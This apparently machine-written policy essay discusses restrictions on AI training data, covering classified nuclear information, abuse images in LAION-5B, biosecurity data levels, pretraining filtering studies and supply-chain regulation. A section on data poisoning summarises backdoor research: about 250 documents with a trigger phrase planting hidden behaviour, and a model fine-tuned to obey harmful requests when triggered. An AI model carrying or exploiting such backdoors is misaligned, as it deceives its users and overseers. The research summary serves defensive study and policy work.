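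Nuclear weapons data is even harder to check for, because the detailed guides to what is classified are often classified too. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never worked for the government. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. A web corpus could therefore contain classified data that nobody leaked. Acquiring such data is a crime only if the person intends to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, so accidental scraping probably isn't one. Passing it on is a crime if the person merely has "reason to believe" that it will be used in those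 ways, which could matter to a developer that releases a model able to repeat it.

### How illegal images got into LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released the image dataset LAION-5B in 2022. According to LAION, the dataset has more than 5.85 billion entries drawn from Common Crawl, each with a link to a picture on the web but not the picture itself. Developers ran a program that fetched the pictures from their original sites. An illegal image could therefore reach a developer's computers without LAION distributing it. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was one of the models trained on these images.

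LAION had filtered the links before releasing them. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, messages on LAION's public chat server show that its leaders knew by 2021 that its datasets might contain abuse images. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* quotes a reply to a researcher's question on that server, which said there was "no guarantee all of them are out". That looks more like awareness of a risk than wilful blindness, since LAION had tried to find the images. A developer that downloaded all the images without screening them would be in a weaker position. Anyone who downloads billions of images from the open web should think it highly probable that a few are illegal, though a prosecutor would still have to show that the developer deliberately avoided finding out.

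In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, David Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for child abuse images in a training dataset. Thiel relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that checks pictures against known abuse images using a hash that survives small changes such as resizing. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the images and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts validated 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the study examined about 32 million entries, roughly half a percent of the dataset, and called its count "a significant undercount".

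Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April, eight months before the study came out.

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and published a cleaned version the following August. It had computed hashes of all the images in early 2023 to protect the dataset against tampering, so it could compare them with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection groups without opening any links. LAION removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, and calls this an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead (LAION, 2024). But the bound covers only material that those groups already knew about.

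LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters flagged as suspicious. This made it safer for people to clean their copies of the old dataset, because they can delete every entry missing from the new version without learning which few of the removed links lead to abuse images.

Models trained on the old dataset were harder to deal with. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel welcomed the cleaned dataset but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" too. Runway ML removed an older version of Stable Diffusion that week. Not all dataset compilers started checking for abuse images, however. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported such images in NudeNet, another image collection, which had been available for download from the website Academic Torrents since June 2019.

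The law has changed less than the datasets. American online services must report abuse images they find, but the statute expressly doesn't require them to search. In 2024 Congress raised the fines for failing to report but still didn't require searches, so a service can avoid finding anything it would have to report by not looking. In Britain, the government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of possessing image generators optimised to make abuse images. A later amendment provided for approved developers and charities to test legally whether models can make such images.

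The publicity around LAION-5B probably changed developers' legal position more than any of this. Before December 2023, a developer with a full copy of the images could credibly say it did not know what they contained, but one that has kept them unchecked since then would find that much harder.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Lists of known files work for abuse images because specialists agree on which images belong on them and the images are illegal everywhere most developers operate. Neither condition holds for data about dangerous viruses, most of which is lawful and useful to vaccine researchers. Biologists also disagree about which parts of that data would help a model design a more dangerous virus.

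Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
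| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | People who go through managed access |
| BDL-2 | What lets certain viruses spread among animals or cross between species | People with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more contagious, harmful or resistant to treatment | People with approval for a particular use |
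| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than the natural form | People screened in advance |

Security would tighten with each level, from audit logs and download limits at BDL-1 to watermarks at BDL-2. At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and would receive only results that had been checked. A model trained there on the most hazardous data might have to stay there, because its weights could retain much of what it learned from the data. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, though not on computers powerful enough to train large AI models.

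The legal restrictions would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can recall every copy of a dataset once it is on the open web, and a law restricting access to it would mostly inconvenience people who obey the law. The proposal therefore would not cover virus sequences already in public databases. It depends on the idea that the most dangerous capabilities need experimental results that are scarce and expensive to produce, such as measurements linking a virus's genes to how it behaves.

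Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and anyone could appeal. The rules would bind companies as well as government-funded laboratories, whereas much existing American research oversight covers only institutions that take federal money.

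The definitions still need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older research policies for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", because reviewers will answer differently. Yet their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They expect the board to replace this wording with lists of virus families, data types and quantities, but those lists will be hard to draw up.

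### Whether any of this is binding

The levels are not yet binding, and existing American rules mostly control physical pathogens. A laboratory must register to hold samples of the most dangerous viruses, but not to store their gene sequences on a computer. Export controls cover some unpublished technical data on listed pathogens but exempt published information. The Data Security Program, which limits foreign access to Americans' genomic data, expressly excludes pathogen data in those datasets. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous experiments that give pathogens new or stronger abilities. The order may prevent the creation of some hazardous data, but it does not limit training.

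*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats the governance of biological data as one of four parts of preventing biological attacks, alongside general-purpose AI models, specialised biological AI tools, and laboratory rules together with the screening of DNA orders. It also includes legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. Bills in Congress have focused more on DNA orders. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, first introduced in 2023, would have required companies that make DNA to screen customers' orders. Such a law might stop someone from building a virus that a model had designed, but it would not affect what the model learned.

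For now, developers decide for themselves which viral data to exclude. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, says that developers without expert guidance have to "make their best guess". Few makers of specialised tools even attempt to exclude such data. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind on 1.4% of biological models other than large language models, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

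### Protein and genome models without viruses

The developers of two well-known biological models left some viral data out of training. The open version of ESM3, which generates proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The training data for Evo 2, which models genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with nucleated cells. Both models did poorly on tasks involving the missing viruses. Evo 2's result is hard to interpret, however, because nobody trained an otherwise identical model with the viruses included.

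Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, which includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained ESM-2 models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. The team trained some models on the full dataset and others on versions with some or all viral proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries), and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

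One test asked the models to rank mutations by how much they would affect a protein, then compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated ranking scores about 0. Removing all viral proteins lowered the largest model's average score on viruses by 0.124 and left its score on other proteins almost unchanged. The filter also mattered more as the models grew:

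| Gain in score from the smallest model to the largest | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Trained without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

This is good evidence that filtering can be selective, but weaker evidence that it makes a model safe. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for most of the loss, and predictions for some other virus families barely changed. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once and did not measure whether the lost performance would have helped anyone do harm.

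They then tried to undo the filter by further training the models on the missing proteins. Models of every size fully regained the ability to guess viral amino acids. At an assumed price of $4 an hour for a processor, this cost about $1 for the 150-million-parameter model, about $15 for the 650-million one and between $47 and $79 for the largest. The cost rises with size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but anyone able to fine-tune a model can afford $79. This matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing their models' weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

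### Filtering text

Language models are a harder case, because hazardous passages are scattered through ordinary documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might teach a model about biological threats. The strongest filter deleted every document with at least two of the terms, removing 8.42% of the main training data. A more selective version sent some of the documents to a classifier and kept those it cleared. The whole pipeline used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

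The test used a public set of questions on relatively harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models judged each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance, but their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the withheld topics, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards added after training.

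Even this resistance costs little to overcome. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a training run of that length costs about $50. The training material is far more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology questions and accompanying documents are part of a larger project that cost its makers over $200,000. An attacker might settle for rougher material, but nobody knows how much worse it would work. The protein result looks so discouraging largely because viral proteins are in free public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably exclude the cost of finding them from their estimate.

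Filtering text also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A model with a search tool might therefore find online what it never learned in training. Adding a second safeguard after training kept the models from using the passage, but no combination of safeguards tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

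Anthropic's experiment produced a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had marked as harmful, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing would score 25%, Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction:

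(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

Both figures are fair, but the unfiltered model had little knowledge to remove. Scores in general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made the filter worse when the team added it, and the resulting model answered slightly more of the harmful questions correctly than an unfiltered one. A buyer therefore can't learn much about a filtered corpus from a supplier's claim that its filter scored 96% on some test.

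Filtering also seems to work better on larger models when the data is text. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering set back the largest model's learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, at a size of 1.8 billion parameters.

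All these models are small by current standards, and the companies with the largest models publish little. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big companies could certainly do such filtering but "don't really tell you anything". A business that adopts such a model cannot check how much hazardous material the filter caught.

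### Why a few hundred documents can matter

For deliberate sabotage, the right measure of a filter or a supplier is the number of bad documents that get through, not the percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. They wrote documents in which the phrase was followed by gibberish, mixed 100, 250 or 500 of them into clean text, and trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

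With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were not protected by training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. A supplier that guarantees 99.9999% of a billion documents are clean could still deliver 1,000 poisoned ones.

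When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. A saboteur at a data-labour vendor might therefore need to plant only a few hundred.

Other experiments suggest that a backdoor may not last. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a subtler attack, in which comments planted in public discussions taught models to favour a particular name. After ordinary instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data changes with its size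 and with how far training has progressed. A buyer therefore cannot rely on the figure of 250 as a constant.

The poisoning results don't show that 250 virology papers that a filter missed would teach a model to design viruses. Scientific skill probably takes many documents that teach different things, whereas poisoned documents all repeat one simple lesson about a phrase that rarely appears in clean text. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* surely missed some relevant text, and the models still learned very little of the subject. A few missed documents are a bigger problem when someone planted them, or when possessing even one is a crime. Thiel's 1,008 confirmed images, for example, made up 0.000017% of LAION-5B.

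### Outbreaks, open science and permitted data

Restricting data about viruses could slow the response to a new one. In an outbreak, laboratories around the world need to share sequences and test results within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but researchers may need the data earlier, to work out whether there is one. The exemption is also effectively permanent, because nobody can take the data back when the outbreak ends.

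Open-science advocates object more broadly that narrow controls tend to spread and that even successful requests take time. America's experience with human genetic data supports them. Committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on a request, and scientists have called some of the decisions arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this criticism, so they want fixed deadlines, appeals and public money for secure computers that small laboratories could use. Pannu replied in Axios that legitimate researchers should have the data but that nobody should post it for anonymous download. This would change nothing for most fields, whose data would be BDL-0, but it would considerably affect virologists, whose ordinary working material starts at BDL-1.

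Pannu also argues that experts keep failing to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth guarding against the worst outcomes even without knowing when they might happen. Taken alone, that argument would justify restricting almost anything. It is more persuasive for the top levels, where there is little data, few people need it, and a mistake could start a pandemic.

The whole scheme could fail if a model can work out the forbidden material from permitted data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models mostly can't, and say they would have to revise the levels if models could. They acknowledge that some models already use gene sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive, without the experimental results that the higher levels are meant to protect.

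The evidence is mixed on whether filtering training data keeps knowledge out of a model. Boyi Wei, Zora Che and colleagues report in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that retraining quickly restored excluded knowledge in some cases, and that filtered models may already contain useful information about viruses that a simple statistical tool can extract. Maiwald and colleagues, however, found that removing only some virus families made their 650-million-parameter model worse mainly at those families, which suggests that it couldn't learn them from the others.

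They also fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On a second set of viral tests, it closed 33% of the gap. But the same extra training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed well ahead, and the gap between the two shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09.

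## Which features would carry over to training-data restrictions

A filter can only remove hazardous data that the developer recognises. To deal with data whose origin a supplier has hidden, lawmakers would need to regulate how it is bought and sold. They could borrow designs from the regimes for minerals, timber and sanctions.

| Feature | Conflict minerals | Timber | Sanctions, export controls and the Xinjiang ban |
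|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer must know | Nothing, because buying is legal; "reason to believe" only triggers further checks | US: lack of due care brings penalties, but an innocent buyer still forfeits the wood. EU: the first placer must establish that the risk is negligible | Nothing for a civil sanctions fine; "knowledge" under many export rules |
| Who must check | US: manufacturers that report to the SEC. EU: importers of metal and ore | US: anyone in the trade. EU: mainly the first placer | Any American company that makes the deal |
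| Depth of tracing | Country of origin, usually through the smelter | US: country of harvest. EU: every plot of land | As far back as the banned place or owner |
| Choke point | Smelters and refiners | Importers | Banks and customs |
| Burden of proof | A company may report that it can't tell | US: on the government. EU: on the importer, before it sells | On the government for sanctions; on the importer for Xinjiang goods |
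| Testing | Mostly audits of records | Anatomy, DNA and isotopes | Isotope tests on cotton |
| Penalty | Bad publicity | Loss of the wood, fines, prison | Fines that depend on conduct, detained goods, prison for wilful violations |

These rules were written for goods that can only be in one place at a time. Anyone can copy a dataset for almost nothing, and copying leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft. A buyer who mixes a bad batch into other data can't always separate it later. Even a few hundred documents among billions can affect a model, and the buyer can't return a trained model to the seller as it could return a crate of flooring.

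Some of these differences make enforcement harder and others make it easier. Lumber Liquidators could have caught a supplier by comparing the amount of wood it imported with the amount allowed by a logging permit. That check doesn't work for data, because a broker can sell the same file a thousand times without exceeding any quota. But the owner of a stolen archive still has every file and can give buyers the hashes to search for. A buyer can also keep a sealed copy of each delivery for inspectors, which a furniture importer can hardly do with its wood.

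### Knowledge and the duty to check

A rule that requires actual knowledge is the easiest to evade, even if courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A due-care rule covers more conduct, but it works best in a trade with established practices. A guitar maker knows that it should check for export bans, whereas buyers of training data have few customs that a court could use to judge their care. Regulators would therefore need to publish a list of checks for training data, as the CNIL and BIS have done in their own fields.

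Strict liability gives developers a reason to find better checks than regulators have thought of, but it also discourages them from using legal data. A developer that faced a large fine for one forbidden table in a billion documents might drop virology altogether, much as banks have dropped customers in risky regions. Strict liability therefore seems acceptable only for a short list of data that developers can realistically detect or do without. The list might include files whose owners supply hashes and the top levels of the scheme that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. For other data, a due-care standard with published checks would do less damage.

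The EU's first-placer rule suits timber better than data, because the first person to release a dataset may have neither money nor staff. An independent developer released Books3, and requiring him to clear its 196,640 books would probably have done little for their authors. Data also doesn't pass through a port where officials could stop it. The closest equivalent is the training run, because nobody can reliably remove the data afterwards, so it makes sense to put the main duty on the company that trains the model. Firms that sell data should have their own duty, because they can question their suppliers and charge for the work.

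Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, argues that American bans on imports made with forced labour don't cover AI companies directly, because phrases such as "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise" imply physical objects. Johnston wants lawmakers to extend supply-chain due diligence laws to AI, mainly to protect people such as the low-paid Kenyan workers who sorted violent text for OpenAI. Partnership on AI's *AI and Human Rights Protecting Data Workers* likewise argues that data supply chains can use what the garment and mineral industries have learned. Both proposals concern working conditions, which are easier to check than the origin of files in a merged corpus, because an inspector can visit an annotation office and ask what it pays.

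### Tracing, proof and testing

Under the Deforestation Regulation, an importer that can locate only 49 of the 50 plots behind a batch can't sell any of it. The same rule for training data would ban nearly every web corpus, because nobody compiling one can identify its millions of authors and the terms each of them set. The SEC's rule is too lenient, because a company that has traced nothing can report that and keep buying.

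How far a developer has to trace its data should depend on the possible harm, not on a target percentage of the corpus. Tracing 99% would be a respectable result for copyright, where the harm grows with the number of works. But the other 1% of a billion documents is ten million, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. An address and a crawl date might be enough for an ordinary web page. A developer buying a company's archive should trace it to that company and find out what it promised its customers, and one buying measurements of dangerous viruses should trace them to the laboratory.

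In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a rebuttable presumption that would shift the burden of proof to developers whose models learn from other models. If a court finds that the training of an original model infringed copyright, any model "principally derived" from it would be presumed tainted. Its developer could rebut this with records of an independent and lawful training history, or by proving that it had removed the taint, for instance by retraining on clean data. They point to a similar rule in patent law, under which a manufacturer accused of using a patented process may have to prove that it used a different one, because outsiders can't see into its factory.

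They are right that the developer holds the records, but their presumption would seldom apply, because it requires a court judgment and developers can settle first. Litigation can also be very slow compared with the life of a model. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020 and won its appeal in 2026. A presumption that was easier to trigger would catch more laundering, but it would also strengthen Mark Lemley's objection in *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* (2017) that a strict rule of this kind could penalise valuable products that don't themselves infringe.

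The Xinjiang presumption has a simpler trigger, since it applies to goods from the region or from a listed company. Data has no equivalent of the region, but a regulator could list vendors it had caught falsifying records and presume that any data from them was restricted. The list would need an ownership test like OFAC's, because a data vendor can close and reopen under another name more cheaply than a cotton mill can. A presumption against all undocumented data would be much too broad, because it would cover most of the data developers now use.

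Testing should play a larger role for data than it does for wood, if it is done at delivery, because tests on a finished model are much weaker. Keeping a sealed copy or a set of hashes would let inspectors search a delivery again when new lists of restricted files appear, as LAION did when it compared its old hashes with those of child-protection groups. The search would still miss thoroughly rewritten material, so testing can't replace the source records.

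### Penalties when the model can't go back

Seizing a dataset is less effective than seizing illegal wood, because the seller still has a copy and the developer still has the model trained on it. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, argues that fixes made after training don't remove the developer's liability. It also argues that forced deletion of the model is a possible remedy, although a court would probably find that excessive for a large model.

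The *Bartz* settlement, which received final approval in July 2026, was milder. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it required Anthropic to destroy the pirated datasets and certify that no deployed model had trained on them. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that, short of deletion, a court could also order royalties, disable only the affected part of a model, or impose a "head-start" injunction, which bars use of the model for as long as lawful development would have taken.

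The head-start injunction suits copyright well. Competitors overtake AI models within months, so four months off the market might hurt a developer more than a fine. The injunction doesn't suit hazardous data, because the model is just as dangerous when the four months are over. Those cases require retraining or permanent limits on access, and neither will help much if the developer has already published the weights.

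### Which firms could play the smelter's part

The developer resembles a smelter, since it receives datasets as separate files and combines them into a model from which nobody can separate them again. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and one audit of each could serve all its customers, as a smelter audit serves phone makers.

Frontier developers are a poor choke point for virus data, though, because Maiwald and colleagues undid the filter on a protein model for less than $80, which any university group could afford. Access to such data has to be restricted at the repository that holds it, before copies spread.

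Other firms could check part of the supply:

- Dataset hosts such as Hugging Face could refuse uploads that have no source record. They would never see a private sale, and a rejected compiler could post the files as a torrent.
- Large data-labour vendors have records of the people and companies that supply them. One audit of Handshake could serve eight AI labs, though it would cover contractors' files but no web pages.
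- Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many developers train. They could demand a signed list of datasets before a large run, but they couldn't easily verify it without reading customers' confidential files. Developers with their own data centres would escape the check.

Nobody knows how concentrated the data trade is. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map links among about 9,700 organisations. They started from 36 model developers, so the map is most complete around the large ones, and they acknowledge that public documents omit private deals. A broker that sells old Slack archives privately could be missing from the map. A regulator would have to collect sales records before concluding that audits of a few vendors would cover most of the trade.

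### One purchase under three designs

Suppose a repository holds measurements of which mutations help certain bird viruses infect mammals, classified as BDL-2 in Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme. Accredited scientists may download them, but the terms forbid resale and any use in training a model without permission. An employee of an aggregator, a firm that combines data from many sources, has an account. The aggregator rewrites 4,000 of the repository's tables as short summaries and adds them to 20 million open-access papers. A vendor buys the collection as "open scientific literature" and sells it for $2 million to a developer, which trains a chatbot on it. A year later, the repository's staff find that the chatbot repeats a false measurement they had planted as a decoy.

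If lawmakers had copied the conflict-minerals rule, the developer would have had to ask in good faith whether the corpus might contain controlled data. The vendor would have passed on the aggregator's assurance that it didn't. Having no reason to doubt this, the developer could have stopped there. Even if it had found the 4,000 summaries, it could have reported them and trained anyway. The government could have penalised nobody for the purchase, and the repository would have had to sue the aggregator for breaking the repository's terms. The evidence that mattered to the regulator would have been the developer's record of its inquiry.

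Under the European timber design, liability depends on where the aggregator is. A domestic aggregator is the first placer and is liable because it sold data it knew was restricted. The vendor only has to collect the reference number of the aggregator's due diligence statement, and the developer only has to keep the vendor's details. If the aggregator is abroad, the vendor becomes the first placer and needs a source for every document. Software can check the sources of 20 million published papers because they have standard identifiers. The 4,000 summaries would have no identifiers, or would have those of papers that don't contain the measurements.

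The Lacey Act's version could also reach the developer. A court would ask whether the developer should have known, and the answer might depend on who bought the data. A team of biologists should have wondered why a collection of published papers contained unpublished measurements, while a general procurement office might reasonably have missed it. The developer would forfeit the corpus in either case, but would lose little if it had already trained on it.

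Under the sanctions design, the aggregator, the vendor and the developer are all civilly liable once the government proves that the corpus contained restricted data. The decoy is strong evidence of this if nobody else has published the false measurement, and the repository's download log leads to the aggregator's employee. Each firm's fine then depends partly on what it knew. The aggregator acted wilfully, so the people responsible might also go to prison. The vendor would pay more than a developer that had asked for sources, searched the delivery and reported the problem when it emerged. If a presumption also applied, a few matching measurements might be enough to make the developer prove that it got them elsewhere.

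| Firm | What it should have asked | What evidence would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Why one account needed 4,000 tables | The download log and the stated research purpose |
| Aggregator | Whether the terms allowed resale and training | The terms its employee accepted |
| Vendor | Which published paper each document came from | A source list, or the lack of one |
| Developer | Who compiled the corpus, and whether it matched restricted data | Its messages to the vendor and any search it ran before training |

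The repository could have prevented the whole affair most cheaply. Under the rules for BDL-3, the tables would never have left its own computer.

### What checking costs and what it saves

Whether the developer in this example would have checked the corpus depends partly on money. Assume that a proper check costs $400,000 and that a corpus of this kind has a 10% chance of containing restricted data. The check finds such data 70% of the time, and the developer can then get a clean replacement at no extra cost. The government detects 20% of violations and fines the developer $50 million for each. These figures are invented. A developer that doesn't check, under a rule that makes it liable anyway, has an expected fine of

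0.10 × 0.20 × $50 million = $1 million.

If it checks, the chance that restricted data gets through falls to 3%, and the expected fine falls to $300,000.

| Rule | Expected cost without a check | Expected cost with a check |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only with actual knowledge | $0 | $400,000 |
| Liable if it should have known, and the check meets the standard | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Strict liability | $1 million | $700,000 |
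| Strict liability, with the fine halved for diligence | $1 million | $550,000 |

Under the actual-knowledge rule, the developer saves $400,000 by not checking. The doctrine of wilful blindness wouldn't change that, because a 10% suspicion is far from a belief in a high probability. Every other rule in the table makes checking the cheaper choice.

The due-care rule seems to reward checking most, but only up to the standard courts expect. Suppose another $50,000 test would raise a check's detection rate from 70% to 95%. Under plain strict liability, the test would cut the expected fine by $250,000, so the developer would buy it. With the diligence discount, the test would still save $125,000. Under due care, it would save nothing unless courts already expected it. Compared with plain strict liability, the discount therefore makes developers more willing to start checking but less eager to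 improve the check. A regulator could reduce that problem by giving a larger discount for better checks.

All of this depends on the government detecting violations. Under plain strict liability, the check pays for itself only if officials detect at least 11% of violations, or about 9% with the discount. They may not reach even 9%, because tests on finished models work poorly. If they detected only 2%, the fine would have to be nearly $290 million to make checking worthwhile without a discount, which a large developer could pay but most brokers couldn't.

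Large penalties can sometimes make up for rare detection. The *Bartz* settlement was about $3,000 a book. If buying and scanning a lawful copy had cost $30, doing so would have been cheaper than risking a penalty of that size whenever the chance of paying it was above 1%. Delay may have mattered more than price, since Amodei had complained of the "slog" of getting books lawfully.

Another solution is to fine developers for missing records, because an inspector can see that a source list is missing without knowing what the data contains. If inspectors visited half of all developers each year and fined those without records $1 million, a developer without records would face an expected fine of $500,000 a year, more than the cost of the check. This would work even if nobody could trace a document inside a model. However, developers could avoid the fine by filling in the form with false answers.

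### Objections

Small developers and academics would feel the cost most. A $400,000 due diligence check would add 0.4% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but it would cost eight times as much as a $50,000 academic run. Johnston accepts that due diligence creates barriers to entry that can benefit large companies. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a British government assessment that small firms would have fewer resources to check whether the models they use comply, whichever option the government chose.

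Johnston replies that such laws would probably cover only large companies and could start gradually. One suggested threshold for a foreign company is $10 million in revenue or 100,000 users in the country concerned. Mukherjee and Chang expect certified clean datasets to lower the cost for small developers, and suspect that the present legal uncertainty deters them more than a clear rule would. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers dealing with open-source AI focus on how developers release systems to the public, which would spare a researcher who never releases the model. These replies are good for copyright but fail for virus data, because a small laboratory's model could be as dangerous as a large company's.

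Developers could also train abroad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts that Getty Images' main claim in Britain over the training of Stability AI's image generator largely fell away because nobody could show that the training had happened there. Lawmakers could attach the duty to selling a model in their market, wherever the developer trained it. Mukherjee and Chang would apply their presumption to models offered in the United States, although the copyright owner would still need to show an infringing act there. As with timber, the documented product might go to strict markets and the rest elsewhere. That would be a smaller problem for a copyright owner than for a health ministry, since a pandemic that begins abroad spreads to other countries. Rules on the most dangerous data therefore need agreement among the countries that hold it.

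Developers say that their suppliers' names are trade secrets. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that the EU's template already lets developers withhold commercially sensitive detail, but recommends that they tell copyright owners on request whether they scraped a particular website. Mukherjee and Chang propose that only outside lawyers and experts see the provenance records in a lawsuit. If the records don't settle the matter, a neutral expert would test the model and report the conclusions without revealing its weights. Smelter auditors similarly see purchases that the public doesn't. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the auditor.

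Free-speech law is a bigger obstacle to restricting hazardous data than to restricting stolen data. In the conflict-minerals case, the judges struck down a compelled label but kept the duties to inquire and report, so a duty to keep records and show them to inspectors looks fairly safe in the United States, though xAI's appeal over AB 2013 may change that. Mukherjee and Chang think their presumption would survive because it doesn't single out any content, but a ban on training with certain virus data plainly would. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacy records and their use in marketing, treating it as a limit on speech. The government would have a much stronger reason for a virus-data ban than Vermont had for its law, and the ban would be easier to defend if it covered only unpublished data in closed repositories.

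The most worrying objection is that checks become paperwork, because this has happened under the other regimes. Companies filed conflict-minerals reports for a decade, but most did not learn where their metal came from. Blankvoort, in *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, accuses large developers of evading even the EU's duty to publish a summary. Johnston found that OpenAI had published a code of conduct for suppliers but no meaningful data on whether they followed it.

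Regulators could make the paperwork harder to fake by testing the people who produce it. An inspector could go undercover, as Findley and colleagues did with shell companies, and offer vendors an archive with an implausible history to see which ones purchase it. This would show whether vendors ask questions, which regulators can't learn from a signed form. Without such tests, the quality of the checks depends on auditors.

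### Who could audit

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

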